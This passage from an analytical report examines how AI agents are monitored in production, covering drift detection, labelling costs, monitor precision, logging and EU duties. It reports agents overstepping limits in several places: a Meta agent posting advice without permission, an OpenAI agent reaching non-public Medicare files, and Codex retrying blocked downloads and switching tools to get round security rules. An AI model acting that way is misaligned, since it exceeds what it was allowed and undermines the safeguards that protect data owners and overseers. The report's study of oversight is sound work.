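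To find out which of the two has changed, the shop has to compare refunds among customers who wrote for the same reason, so it needs a reliable record of those reasons. Like the measure in *RADE*, these comparisons can also miss a refund of £400 instead of £40, because the agent calls the same tools as often as before and a message with one amount has nearly the same embedding as a message with the other.

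Researchers who track suppliers' models avoid the problem of changing customers by always sending the same input. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send just the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because a server's other traffic and hardware affect the arithmetic slightly. So they average each token's log probability over several requests in each period and calculate

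S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

They then pool the replies from both periods, split them at random many times, and count how many splits give a difference at least as large as S. If very few do, something has changed.

In laboratory tests on five small open models, the method detected changes as small as one extra training step. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while a rival method that compares longer answers would cost $146. Chauvin and colleagues also ran it on live services, checking 189 endpoints (addresses where a supplier offers a model) from ten suppliers every hour for more than four months. At six of the suppliers they found 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year.

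Nobody knows how many of the 36 made the models worse. The method reacts to a new chip, a new version of the server software or a new model, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately don't try to distinguish them. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which even a tiny change in the model strongly affects the mix of answers, and then monitors those answers. So far the evidence for its accuracy comes from the laboratory.

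Any method that sends only a few requests can miss intermittent faults. Chauvin and colleagues used ten replies from each version in their laboratory tests. In early August 2025, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, so ten independent requests would all have reached the right servers 92% of the time.

### Scoring samples of live runs

To measure quality on current work, someone has to take a random sample of live runs and decide which succeeded. This requires a great many labels, but it avoids stale test sets and gives the number the operator wants, provided the mix of tasks is similar or the operator corrects for differences.

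Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 95% to 93%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). For two independent samples of equal size, the number of runs needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

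| Success falls from 95% to | Labelled runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 94% | 8,200 |
| 93% | 2,200 |
| 90% | 430 |
| 85% | 140 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per run, reviewing 2,200 runs from each period takes 183 hours per period. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day needs 22 days to produce 2,200 runs. Meanwhile, a fall in the success rate from 95% to 93% would have raised the number of failed tasks by 40%.

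The formula also suggests why the fault was so hard to see before 29 August 2025 and so obvious to users afterwards. If 95% of requests normally succeeded and every misrouted request failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the success rate to 94.2%. Detecting that drop would have taken about 14,000 labelled requests in each period. When misrouting peaked at 16%, about 70 would have been enough. Misrouted requests often got usable answers, so both sample sizes would in fact have been larger.

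Testing with fixed tasks takes somewhat fewer runs, because the same tasks appear in both periods and differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Still, if we treat the runs as independent, a daily set of 50 tasks can reliably detect a fall from 95% only if it is to about 76% or lower. With a week's results combined, it can detect a fall to about 89%.

A language model can do the labelling, but its errors make a change in the failure rate harder to detect. The judge that Dubey measured caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. When true failures rise from 5% to 7%, the share of runs it flags rises only from 7.7% to 8.7%. Detecting that increase takes about 12,000 judged runs in each period, instead of 2,200 labelled ones. Judged runs are much cheaper than labelled ones, so using the judge may still be worthwhile. But the judge can also drift. If its supplier updated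 it and its false-positive rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2%, the operator would see about the same increase in flagged runs even if the agent hadn't changed. Regularly testing the judge on a fixed set of runs with known outcomes would reveal this, but the operator would have another set to maintain.

### Fifty customer groups at once

An overall success rate can hide a decline that affects only some customers, as the routing fault did. Testing each group of customers separately can reveal such a decline, but it also produces false alarms. If an operator tests 50 groups at the 5% level and the agent has not changed, the expected number of false alarms is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 per round. If the groups' results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. An operator who tests every week would investigate about 130 false alarms a year.

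The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group is then tested at the 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round at or below 5%. The stricter level raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.29, so detecting a fall from 95% to 93% in one group now takes about 4,800 labelled runs in each period, or 240,000 for all 50 groups. Less strict corrections tolerate a certain share of false alarms among all the alarms, but none of them reduces the number of runs to what a review team could read.

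Testing more often produces more false alarms, just as testing more groups does. Checking 189 endpoints every hour at the 5% significance level would produce about 227 false alarms a day, so these monitors need much stricter thresholds.

The problem is also relevant to Anthropic's 3% drop. The engineers removed different lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a decline. With enough combinations of lines and evaluations, one will show a decline by chance. The drop appeared with two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report how many combinations it tried or how much the score varies between identical runs. Reverting the instruction was sensible anyway, since the only downside was some extra words.

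### Drift indices proposed in 2026

Several proposals combine signals into a single score for an agent. The most detailed is the Agent Stability Index from *Agent Drift*, the source of the 73-interaction estimate. It has 12 components in four groups, weighted 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and each component is scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The components include the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, how often the agent picks each tool and in what order, how often cooperating agents agree, and how often a person has to step in. The software compares rolling windows of 50 interactions with the agent's first 20 and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

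All the evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows. Drifting systems succeeded on 50.6% of tasks and stable ones on 87.3%, but those figures reflect the model of drift built into the simulation. No one has yet shown that a low score predicts failure in a deployed agent.

The index could also miss a collapse in a single component. Each tool-use component contributes a third of 25%, or about 0.083. If an agent started at 0.94, the average for the simulated control group, and one of these components fell to zero while the others held steady, the index would fall to about 0.86, which would not trigger an alarm. An operator would learn more from the 12 component scores than from their average. A baseline of 20 interactions is also very short, given how many runs it takes to measure even a large change in success.

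*Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores drift by using embeddings to compare each prompt with examples of wanted and unwanted patterns, then labels the prompt aligned, deviating or neutral. The thresholds come from 100 synthetic prompts, half aligned and half deviating. With only 50 aligned prompts, even a result with no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 6%. Users can mark alerts as right or wrong, and the system adjusts its examples accordingly after checking that the new ones do no worse on the test set. The paper's claim that asking users about doubtful cases first would cut their work tenfold is theoretical, and a study with real users is still to come.

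ProxyDrift, the system described in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, has evidence from a live service with hundreds of millions of users. It replaces each query with a set of structured labels and compares their distribution over time. Engineers can therefore study changes without reading what people wrote, which would have eased one of Anthropic's difficulties in 2025. The labels also carry some information about whether users were satisfied. But ProxyDrift measures what users ask, and its developers leave linking this to the quality of the application's work for later. In the recall example, it could show the shop that customers' requests had changed, which would help explain the jump in refunds, but it couldn't confirm that the agent had handled them correctly.

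## Two live deployments whose accuracy could not be measured

To calculate a monitor's precision, an operator needs alarms and a check of which ones were right. Two deployments from 2026 each lacked one of these. A monitor that reads a personal assistant's output raised no alarms during its trial. A commercial product flags about 210,000 interactions a day, but its maker hasn't published how many are flagged correctly.

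### A monitor built from past incidents

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs an assistant on a single Mac that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner news digests and analyses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. In one, a bug put error messages where a language model expected notes, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 22 failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and someone eventually found about 70% of them by reading the output as an ordinary user would.

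*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) reports an attempt to automate that reading. Every morning at 6:30, a program called the observer scans what the assistant has produced. It first applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents, including one that looks for error codes in text meant for the user and another that looks for repeated filler. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. The software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text, and rejects the model's report of a problem if no quotations are left. Wu required this evidence because an early version of the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of a document and then reported that the document was cut off.

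Many failures produce nothing for the observer to read. Of 24 incidents Wu labelled, three were fully visible to the observer and five were partly visible. The other 16 were failures such as a scheduled job that never ran.

In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six examples of past failures and flagged none of four sound outputs. They missed all four examples of failures they weren't written to catch, such as an invented conference acceptance. The six catches show that the rules detect the incidents they were based on. Four sound outputs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, and it could be as high as 53%.

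Wu also tested the observer by deliberately introducing faults into it, rather than into the assistant's work. For each of the six examples, Wu switched off the relevant rule and confirmed that the observer then missed the example. This "sabotage" shows that every rule has an effect, which is worth checking in a system where 67 other checks had run empty code for months. It doesn't measure what share of new failures the observer would catch.

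### Rules fixed before the results

Wu built the observer with help from Claude, and the two would also judge whether it worked. To limit wishful thinking, Wu used pre-registration, a practice borrowed from experimental science, and committed to the rules of the analysis before seeing the data.

The observer first ran in shadow mode, where it recorded verdicts that had no effect. It had to meet three criteria before moving to enforcing mode: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either one confirmed true alarm or a period with no alarms, and almost no cost on quiet days. In enforcing mode, an alarm lowers the assistant's quality score and alerts a person, but it doesn't block anything.

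On its first live run, the observer raised a false alarm over star ratings that about ten sources routinely repeated. Wu corrected the rule the same day. The observer raised no alarms over the next 26 days and passed.

A program that did nothing would also have passed, since it would raise no false alarms, produce a clean period and cost nothing. Just before the change, Wu discovered that the observer never loaded the file containing its mode setting, so switching it to enforcing mode would have had no effect. Another bug, found on the first day of enforcement, kept alarms from reaching the quality score.

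The plan for the enforcing period listed three things to measure, labelled H1 to H3 like hypotheses, but predicted no values for them. H1 was the precision of live alarms, and H2 was the time the observer took to detect a failure. H3 was whether the observer or a person found each failure first, and any failure that a person found first counted as a miss by the observer. Wu also promised to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence.

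The paper's abstract says this plan was made before the enforcing period began, but elsewhere the paper dates it to 31 July, four days after the first day that counted, 27 July. Wu says the plan was in place before anyone read the period's data. The discrepancy matters less because there were no alarms to classify.

### Twelve days without an alarm

The observer raised no alarms in the 12 days from 27 July to 7 August. Precision would be zero divided by zero, so Wu reports it as undefined rather than 100%.

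The quiet period does put a loose limit on false alarms. If the chance of one is p on each day and days are independent, the chance of 12 days without any is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 22%, so a daily chance of up to 22% is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. That would mean about 80 days with a false alarm in a year. Longer quiet periods give tighter limits:

| Days without a false alarm | Highest daily chance at 95% confidence |
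|---|---|
| 12 (the enforcing period) | 22% |
| 38 (with the 26 shadow days) | 7.6% |
| 68 (with later enforcing days, but not the shadow days) | 4.3% |

The third row includes 56 more enforcing days that Wu had counted by 5 October. These also passed without an alarm, although Wu had added new checks by then.

The daily results are probably not independent. The star ratings would have set off the observer every morning until someone corrected the rule. If most false alarms come from recurring causes like this, 12 quiet days with the same sources amount to little more than one observation, and a new source with an unusual layout could cause false alarms every day.

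The 12 days provide almost no evidence about missed failures. At the earlier rate of about three fully readable incidents in eight weeks, the chance of seeing none in 12 days is roughly even. Wu adds that repairs after those incidents had probably made new ones rarer.

After the trial, the observer missed two problems in the nightly summaries. On 18 August, while reading one, Wu noticed that it had invented a credibility label and overrated a social media source. Later that month, nearly all the citations in the summaries turned out to come from a single month. Wu wrote a new check for each problem. The misses fall outside the registered period, so they aren't counted in its results, but they make it hard to read the observer's long silence as a sign that the assistant was working well.

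### The limit of 24 hours

Wu says that the observer would detect a failure within 24 hours, whereas people took between 13 hours and 60 days. The 24-hour limit holds only for failures the observer can recognise, and it comes from reading everything once a day. Running the observer every hour would cut the limit to one hour without making it any better at recognising failures. As Wu acknowledges, there were no detection times to measure because there were no true alarms.

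The comparison with people is also uneven. The 60-day failure was a backup that macOS had been blocking, a kind of incident the observer can't read about. Incidents involving fabricated content, which the observer is meant to catch, had lasted hours or days.

### 210,000 flags a day

In June 2026, the software security company Codenotary announced that its product AgentMon was monitoring more than three million agent interactions a day for customers, and that about 7% of them triggered a detection. That is about 210,000 flags a day, which the company describes as "potentially unsafe or non-compliant AI events". They include exposed passwords, attempts to exceed approved limits, repeated retries and heavy token use. The announcement does not include a breakdown by type, a definition of an interaction or the results of any review.

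By July, the volume had passed five million interactions a day, according to Help Net Security's *Codenotary launches AI security platform that learns from AI agent behavior* (2026). Codenotary claimed that a new version reduced false positives, but again gave no figure.

Without labels that say which flags were right, the count is compatible with almost any precision. The flags can't contain more real problems than there are in all the traffic, which gives an upper limit for each assumed base rate:

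| Assumed share of interactions that are unacceptable | Real problems per day | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 14% |
| 7 in 100 | 210,000 | 100% |

Each limit assumes that AgentMon catches every problem. If it misses some, the precision is lower.

Labelling the flags would also require deciding which ones count as correct. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes how the security company's detection rules reacted to programming agents on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. One rule, which blocks programs that decrypt the login data stored in a browser, fired when Claude Code used an add-on to control a browser. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule was right to fire. A reviewer could label that flag correct or false, and the choice could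 greatly change a product's measured precision.

In a separate Sophos analysis, 86 of its security cases over 12 months carried a tag for AI involvement, but analysts who reviewed them one by one confirmed 34 as hostile uses of AI. Another 25 were harmless developer tools, and the remaining 27 merely contained an AI keyword.

### More alerts than people can read

If one reviewer can handle 100 alerts a day, at just under five minutes each, reading 210,000 flags in a day takes 2,100 reviewers. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) allows ten minutes per alert, or 48 per analyst per day, which would require about 4,400 reviewers. By comparison, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's security alerts, most commonly have two to ten people.

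Each team receives only some of AgentMon's flags. Codenotary doesn't say how many customers AgentMon has, but if 300 customers split the flags equally, each would get 700 a day and need seven reviewers. Seven people would be most of a typical team, which also has other alerts to read.

Security teams have worked under such loads for years. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a research computing centre with a nine-person security team. The team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, or at least 2,600 per person, although software handled some automatically. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. About 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, like the browser case at Sophos.

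Teams respond by leaving alerts unread, but estimates of how many vary widely. A survey of 250 security professionals reported in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives 28%, the SANS Institute paper gives nearly half, and an article in The Hacker News (2026) gives about 60%. Vendors supplied or sponsored much of this material and have an interest in large numbers, so it is better evidence that a backlog exists than of how large it is.

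Reviewers can miss an important alarm in a backlog. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the American retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013. Target's new detection software recognised the malware and raised an alarm. One security team passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. The software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. According to the paper, most security teams avoid automatic responses because frequent false alarms have made them distrust the tools. False alarms can therefore lead an organisation to stop using automatic gates, as well as use up its reviewers' attention.

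Better rules can reduce the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that intrusion rules create much more work when they don't limit repeated alerts or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broad rules, meant to catch more, also add work. For agents, a rule could combine 50 retries of the same call into a single alert.

### Audits of random samples

Measuring precision takes far less work than responding to every flag. A random sample of 400 flags would be enough to estimate AgentMon's precision to within about five percentage points, and one reviewer could read it in four days. Codenotary or a large customer could do this with little effort, provided the reviewers could see enough of each run to judge whether the flag was correct.

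Missed problems are harder to measure because they are scattered among millions of unflagged interactions. Teams that investigate only severe alerts never learn what they missed in the rest. Even reading every alert wouldn't be enough, because some attacks can't be identified from alerts at all. In Yang and colleagues' data, this was true of four of the 11 successful attacks, which the researchers knew about only from separate incident reports.

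Random samples avoid this selection, but the people reviewing them tend to miss problems that are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as they became rarer. In another experiment, people trained on a set of alarms in which 12% were real later caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than people trained on a set in which 52% were real. An audit of ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is fine, will probably understate the number of misses.

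What the agent does after a flag is a label that is easier to collect. Codenotary's free tool for Claude Code, AgentMon Live, sends work back to the agent if it looks unfinished. In one user's two-day trial, it did so 59 times, and the agent then did substantial further work in 12 cases, according to FOSS Force's *AgentMon Live* (2026). Codenotary sponsors the FOSS Force site. The 20% of flags that led to substantial work is not a measure of precision, because an agent may do more work simply because the tool sent the work back, and some of the other 47 flags may have been right but needed only a small correction.

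### Planted faults

An operator who plants a fault knows the right answer without asking a reviewer. If Wu had put an old error page into a test digest every week, the results would have shown whether the observer was broken or just had nothing to report. Planted faults can measure the false-negative rate, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Dubey's alarm, for instance, caught many injected loops but did poorly on failures that arose naturally. Planted faults also can't show precision in live use, because the operator decides how many faults there are.

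Wu's system provides an extreme case of this bias. One alert was supposed to sound when no language model was available. It searched another program's output for a particular phrase, but that program had never written the phrase. The alert still passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

Planted faults can contaminate real records too. For about two months, the observer's tests wrote invented failures into its live score history roughly three times a day. Wu found them only when collecting data for the decision about enforcement.

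### Shadow running

In shadow running, a check records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Flagged actions go ahead, so reviewers can see what they led to. When a live gate blocks a deletion, reviewers can only guess whether anyone would have missed the file. The drawback of shadow running is that harmful actions also go ahead. Someone also still has to judge the outcomes, because the check's verdict doesn't establish whether an action was harmful.

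Shadow running is good at exposing recurring false alarms, such as those involving star ratings. It is worse at predicting how a gate will perform, because agents react to being blocked. In one of Sophos's examples, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and a rule blocked it. Codex tried several variations of the command over the next ten minutes, then switched to a second tool, which another rule blocked. In shadow mode, the first download would probably have succeeded, and the log would contain one flag instead of several.

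## Monitoring all of an organisation's agents

The flags from a single product can already occupy most of a security team, so a large organisation, which may run dozens of agents from different suppliers, can't watch them all equally closely. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, propose that an organisation should base how closely it monitors each agent on the risk that agent carries. They argue that the level of monitoring currently depends on engineering budgets.

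They ask each organisation to record important events rather than every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor high-stakes agents far more heavily than the rest. They also want the industry to agree on a shared format for agents' records that includes privacy protections from the start.

### Stakes, reversibility and what an agent can do

Srikumar was also the first author of an earlier report, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from September 2025. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups. In the report, three factors determine how much real-time monitoring an agent needs:

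| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Handling sensitive personal or financial data, working in a regulated field, changing critical code | Scheduling, summarising, writing a CV |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo an action | Making payments, deleting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Choosing and combining tools freely, keeping memory between sessions | Following a fixed workflow with fixed tools |

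Srikumar and Nguyen's main example is a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. These agents handle sensitive data in a regulated field, so they need much closer monitoring than an agent that summarises meeting notes.

The factors can also guide choices within a run. The bank could skip checks when an agent reads an application. It might accept the delay of a gate before the agent sends a refusal letter, because nobody can unsend it, but only monitor the agent when it opens an account, because staff can still freeze the account an hour later.

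### Reconstructing one client's application

Suppose the bank's agent refuses a man an account in March, and he complains in June. To find out what happened, the bank needs records of at least six events. The division of records in this table is invented but plausible:

| Event | Who holds the full record |
|---|---|
| The client submits his application and passport | The bank |
| The agent's language model reads the file and chooses each step | The bank, if it logged the calls, and the model's supplier |
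| An outside service compares the passport with a photograph | The identity-checking firm |
| The agent requests a credit history | The credit bureau |
| Another company's agent screens the client for compliance risks | That company |
| The agent refuses the application | The bank |

The bank's own log might show only that the identity check passed, the credit score was 540 and the screening agent returned "refer". By June, the credit bureau may have corrected an error in the man's file, and the identity-checking firm may have deleted his photograph. The screening company may use its own case numbers, which the bank can't match to its own run. Running the agent again wouldn't settle the matter either, since it may now give a different answer.

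Few organisations can avoid this by using only their own systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, so a bank may struggle to learn in advance what its suppliers check.

Sometimes no single firm's record contains the fault. For example, one firm's screening agent might use "refer" to mean that a person should look at the case, while a bank's agent treats it as a refusal. Each agent would be following its own instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warns of such failures, which arise between agents and can't be addressed by any single organisation's controls.

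### What complete logs would cost

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that retaining and processing a record of everything would be impractically expensive, but they give no figures. A rough estimate suggests that storage would be the smaller part of the expense.

Assume that the bank takes on 5,000 clients a day, that each run has 40 steps, and that each step adds 1,000 tokens of text, or about 4 kilobytes. The agent's model receives the whole run so far at every step, so its inputs over one run add up to

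1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 40) = 820,000 tokens

of which only 40,000 are new. Assume also that the bank keeps its logs for six months, that storage costs $0.03 per gigabyte per month, and that a language model acting as a judge costs $1 per million tokens it reads.

| What the bank does | Volume per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stores each new piece of text once | 0.8 GB | $50 |
| Stores the full input to every model call | 16.4 GB | $1,100 |
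| Has a judge read each finished run once | 200 million tokens | $73,000 |
| Has a judge read the run so far at every step | 4.1 billion tokens | $1.5 million |

Backups, search indexes and scanned passports would add to the storage bill, but even if they multiplied it by 100, storing every input would cost about $110,000 a year, far less than having a judge check every step. The judge would process as much input as the agent's model, so at equal prices it would double the cost of input. Partnership on AI likewise warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Suppliers often charge less for text a model has recently processed, which would reduce the bills for both the agent and the judge.

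As a way to reduce logging, Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may record only one data packet in 1,000. That is enough to estimate traffic flows, but it would ruin the record of an agent's run. If the bank kept one event in 1,000 at random, the chance of keeping both the credit request and the refusal from the same run would be one in a million. Keeping one whole run in 1,000 would preserve the sequence but leave the bank with no record to consult for most complaints. Since text is cheap to store, the bank would do better to keep complete records for its high-stakes agents and save money by limiting how much of them a judge reads.

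### The cost of checking with a model

To show that checking is expensive, Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for prohibited content. They say these can raise the cost of running the model by more than 20%. That was true of the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that it added 23.7%, based on the average length of 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai.

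The cost has since fallen sharply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four designs:

| Design | Compute, relative to the earlier generation |
|---|---|
| Earlier generation: one classifier for the request, another for the answer | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150% |
| A small classifier that passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one | 27.8% |
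| A probe that passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier | 3.5% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the earlier generation added 23.7% to that cost, the newest design adds 0.035 × 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design. Srikumar and Nguyen mention the fall to about 1% later in their article, so the 20% figure for the cost of such classifiers is out of date.

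The bank probably couldn't match that price. A probe costs almost nothing to run because it is a simple calculation on the numbers a model produces internally while it writes, but a customer who rents a model over the internet normally can't access those numbers. The bank would have to rely on its supplier's probe or pay for separate classifiers. By the same arithmetic, the two-classifier design would add about 6.6%.

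These classifiers also have an easier task than a monitor for agents. They detect content related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whereas the bank's monitor would have to follow a long run and judge whether a refusal was justified. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, and says this takes significant compute.

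Screening in two stages should still save the bank money. If a cheap first check passed 5.5% of steps to the judge, the judge's annual cost would fall from $1.5 million to about $82,000, though the bank would also pay for the first check. The share passed on could well be higher for agents, since auto mode's first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions.

### How long two incidents went undetected

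Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent's role was less direct. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, a colleague used an agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee who followed the agent's advice then exposed a large amount of data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

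The exposure lasted more than two hours. ITPro doesn't report when anyone first noticed it, so it is unclear how long detection took. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said no user data was mishandled.

A monitor watching the agent's actions would have recorded only a forum post. It could have flagged the post as unauthorised, but it could have predicted the harm only by recognising that the advice was bad and that somebody would follow it.

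The delay was much longer in Australia, where an internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
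| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, so it must have kept enough of a record to identify the breach. That record didn't lead to an alarm in June. Better monitoring could have removed most of the first 54 days of the delay. The other 34 days passed after OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, so no detector would have shortened them.

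OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The Australian government set up a taskforce. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI apologised and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, even with partial information (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

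The two incidents illustrate a difficulty with assigning agents to risk tiers. Answering a colleague's question and looking up health statistics both sound like low-stakes work, so both agents would have received little attention if their tiers had been based on the task alone. Applying Partnership on AI's third factor would have worked better for the OpenAI agent, which had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Two incidents that made the news are not enough to establish how long detection usually takes.

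### Shared formats for agents' records

A shared format would help the bank match its records with other firms'. The main effort to create one comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. In 2025, its *AI Agent Observability* described a fragmented field in which some toolkits for building agents produced records themselves and others relied on outside tools.

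OpenTelemetry has standard names for steps in a run, such as "invoke_agent" for starting an agent and "execute_tool" for a tool call. According to Kanerika's *AI agent observability* (2026), these names still had "Development" status in October, so they may still change.

A separate change makes it easier to follow one request across several firms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent observability what to track first* explains that the 28 July 2026 version of MCP specifies how a tracing identifier travels with each tool call. If the bank's agent attaches an identifier to its credit request, the bureau can store its record under the same identifier, and an investigator can later match the two records.

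This works only if the bureau keeps its record and agrees to share it, which a technical standard can't guarantee. The toolkits must also produce the records, and Partnership on AI's *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* finds that current toolkits don't do so consistently.

Some activity never reaches the agent's log. If an agent runs a script, the log may contain the command but not the other programs the script started, the files it opened or the sites it contacted. Gradient Flow's *Are Your AI Agents Flying Blind in Production?* recommends also recording these at the operating-system level. Even a complete record can show only that a credit bureau returned a score of 540, not whether the score belonged to the right person.

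### Monitoring duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, so the bank's agent could be one. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
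| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Monitoring in use | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Inform the provider and the authorities |

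*OTel Report 2026* (2026), from the software vendor Kovrr, cites deployers' duty to keep logs for at least six months as a reason to adopt a standard log format. But the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. The bank could comply fully and still be unable to explain the refusal in March, because the missing records belong to the credit bureau and the screening company.

The Act also doesn't require software to check every action as it happens. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on when the provider learns of it, so a provider that detects an incident late can report it late without missing the deadline.

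None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

### Privacy, false assurance and the case for restricting agents

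Complete logs of the bank's agents would contain passports, credit histories and suspicions about clients, so thieves would value them and curious employees would be tempted to read them. Srikumar and Nguyen propose deciding in advance what to log, who can read it and how long the firm keeps it. The Agentic AI Foundation's sample record includes a field confirming that software removed sensitive details before the record left the system.

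Removing details can also make a fault impossible to find. If the log omits the passport number, nobody can check whether the agent requested the credit history of the right person. The bank could instead replace each passport number with its own code, and use that code wherever the number appears. An investigator could then see that two steps used different passports without learning either number. The bank would have to guard the key that generates the codes. Free text, such as an agent's summary of a client's finances, is much harder to disguise.

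Monitoring can also create false confidence. A bank that sees few alarms may give its agents more freedom, even though the monitor may be missing failures, as Wu's observer did. Partnership on AI acknowledges that a poorly calibrated system can overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures, and recommends several layers of checks. These layers help less if they all miss the same failures. The bank can test for this by planting known faults and by reviewing random runs that raised no alarm, including runs by agents in its lowest tier. Both tests cost money, so the bank's budget should cover them as well as the monitoring software.

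Srikumar and Nguyen also defend monitoring against critics who would rather restrict agents, for example by running them in a sandbox (a closed environment with limited access to other systems). They argue that monitoring is for failures nobody predicted, while restrictions "assume you can predict failures".

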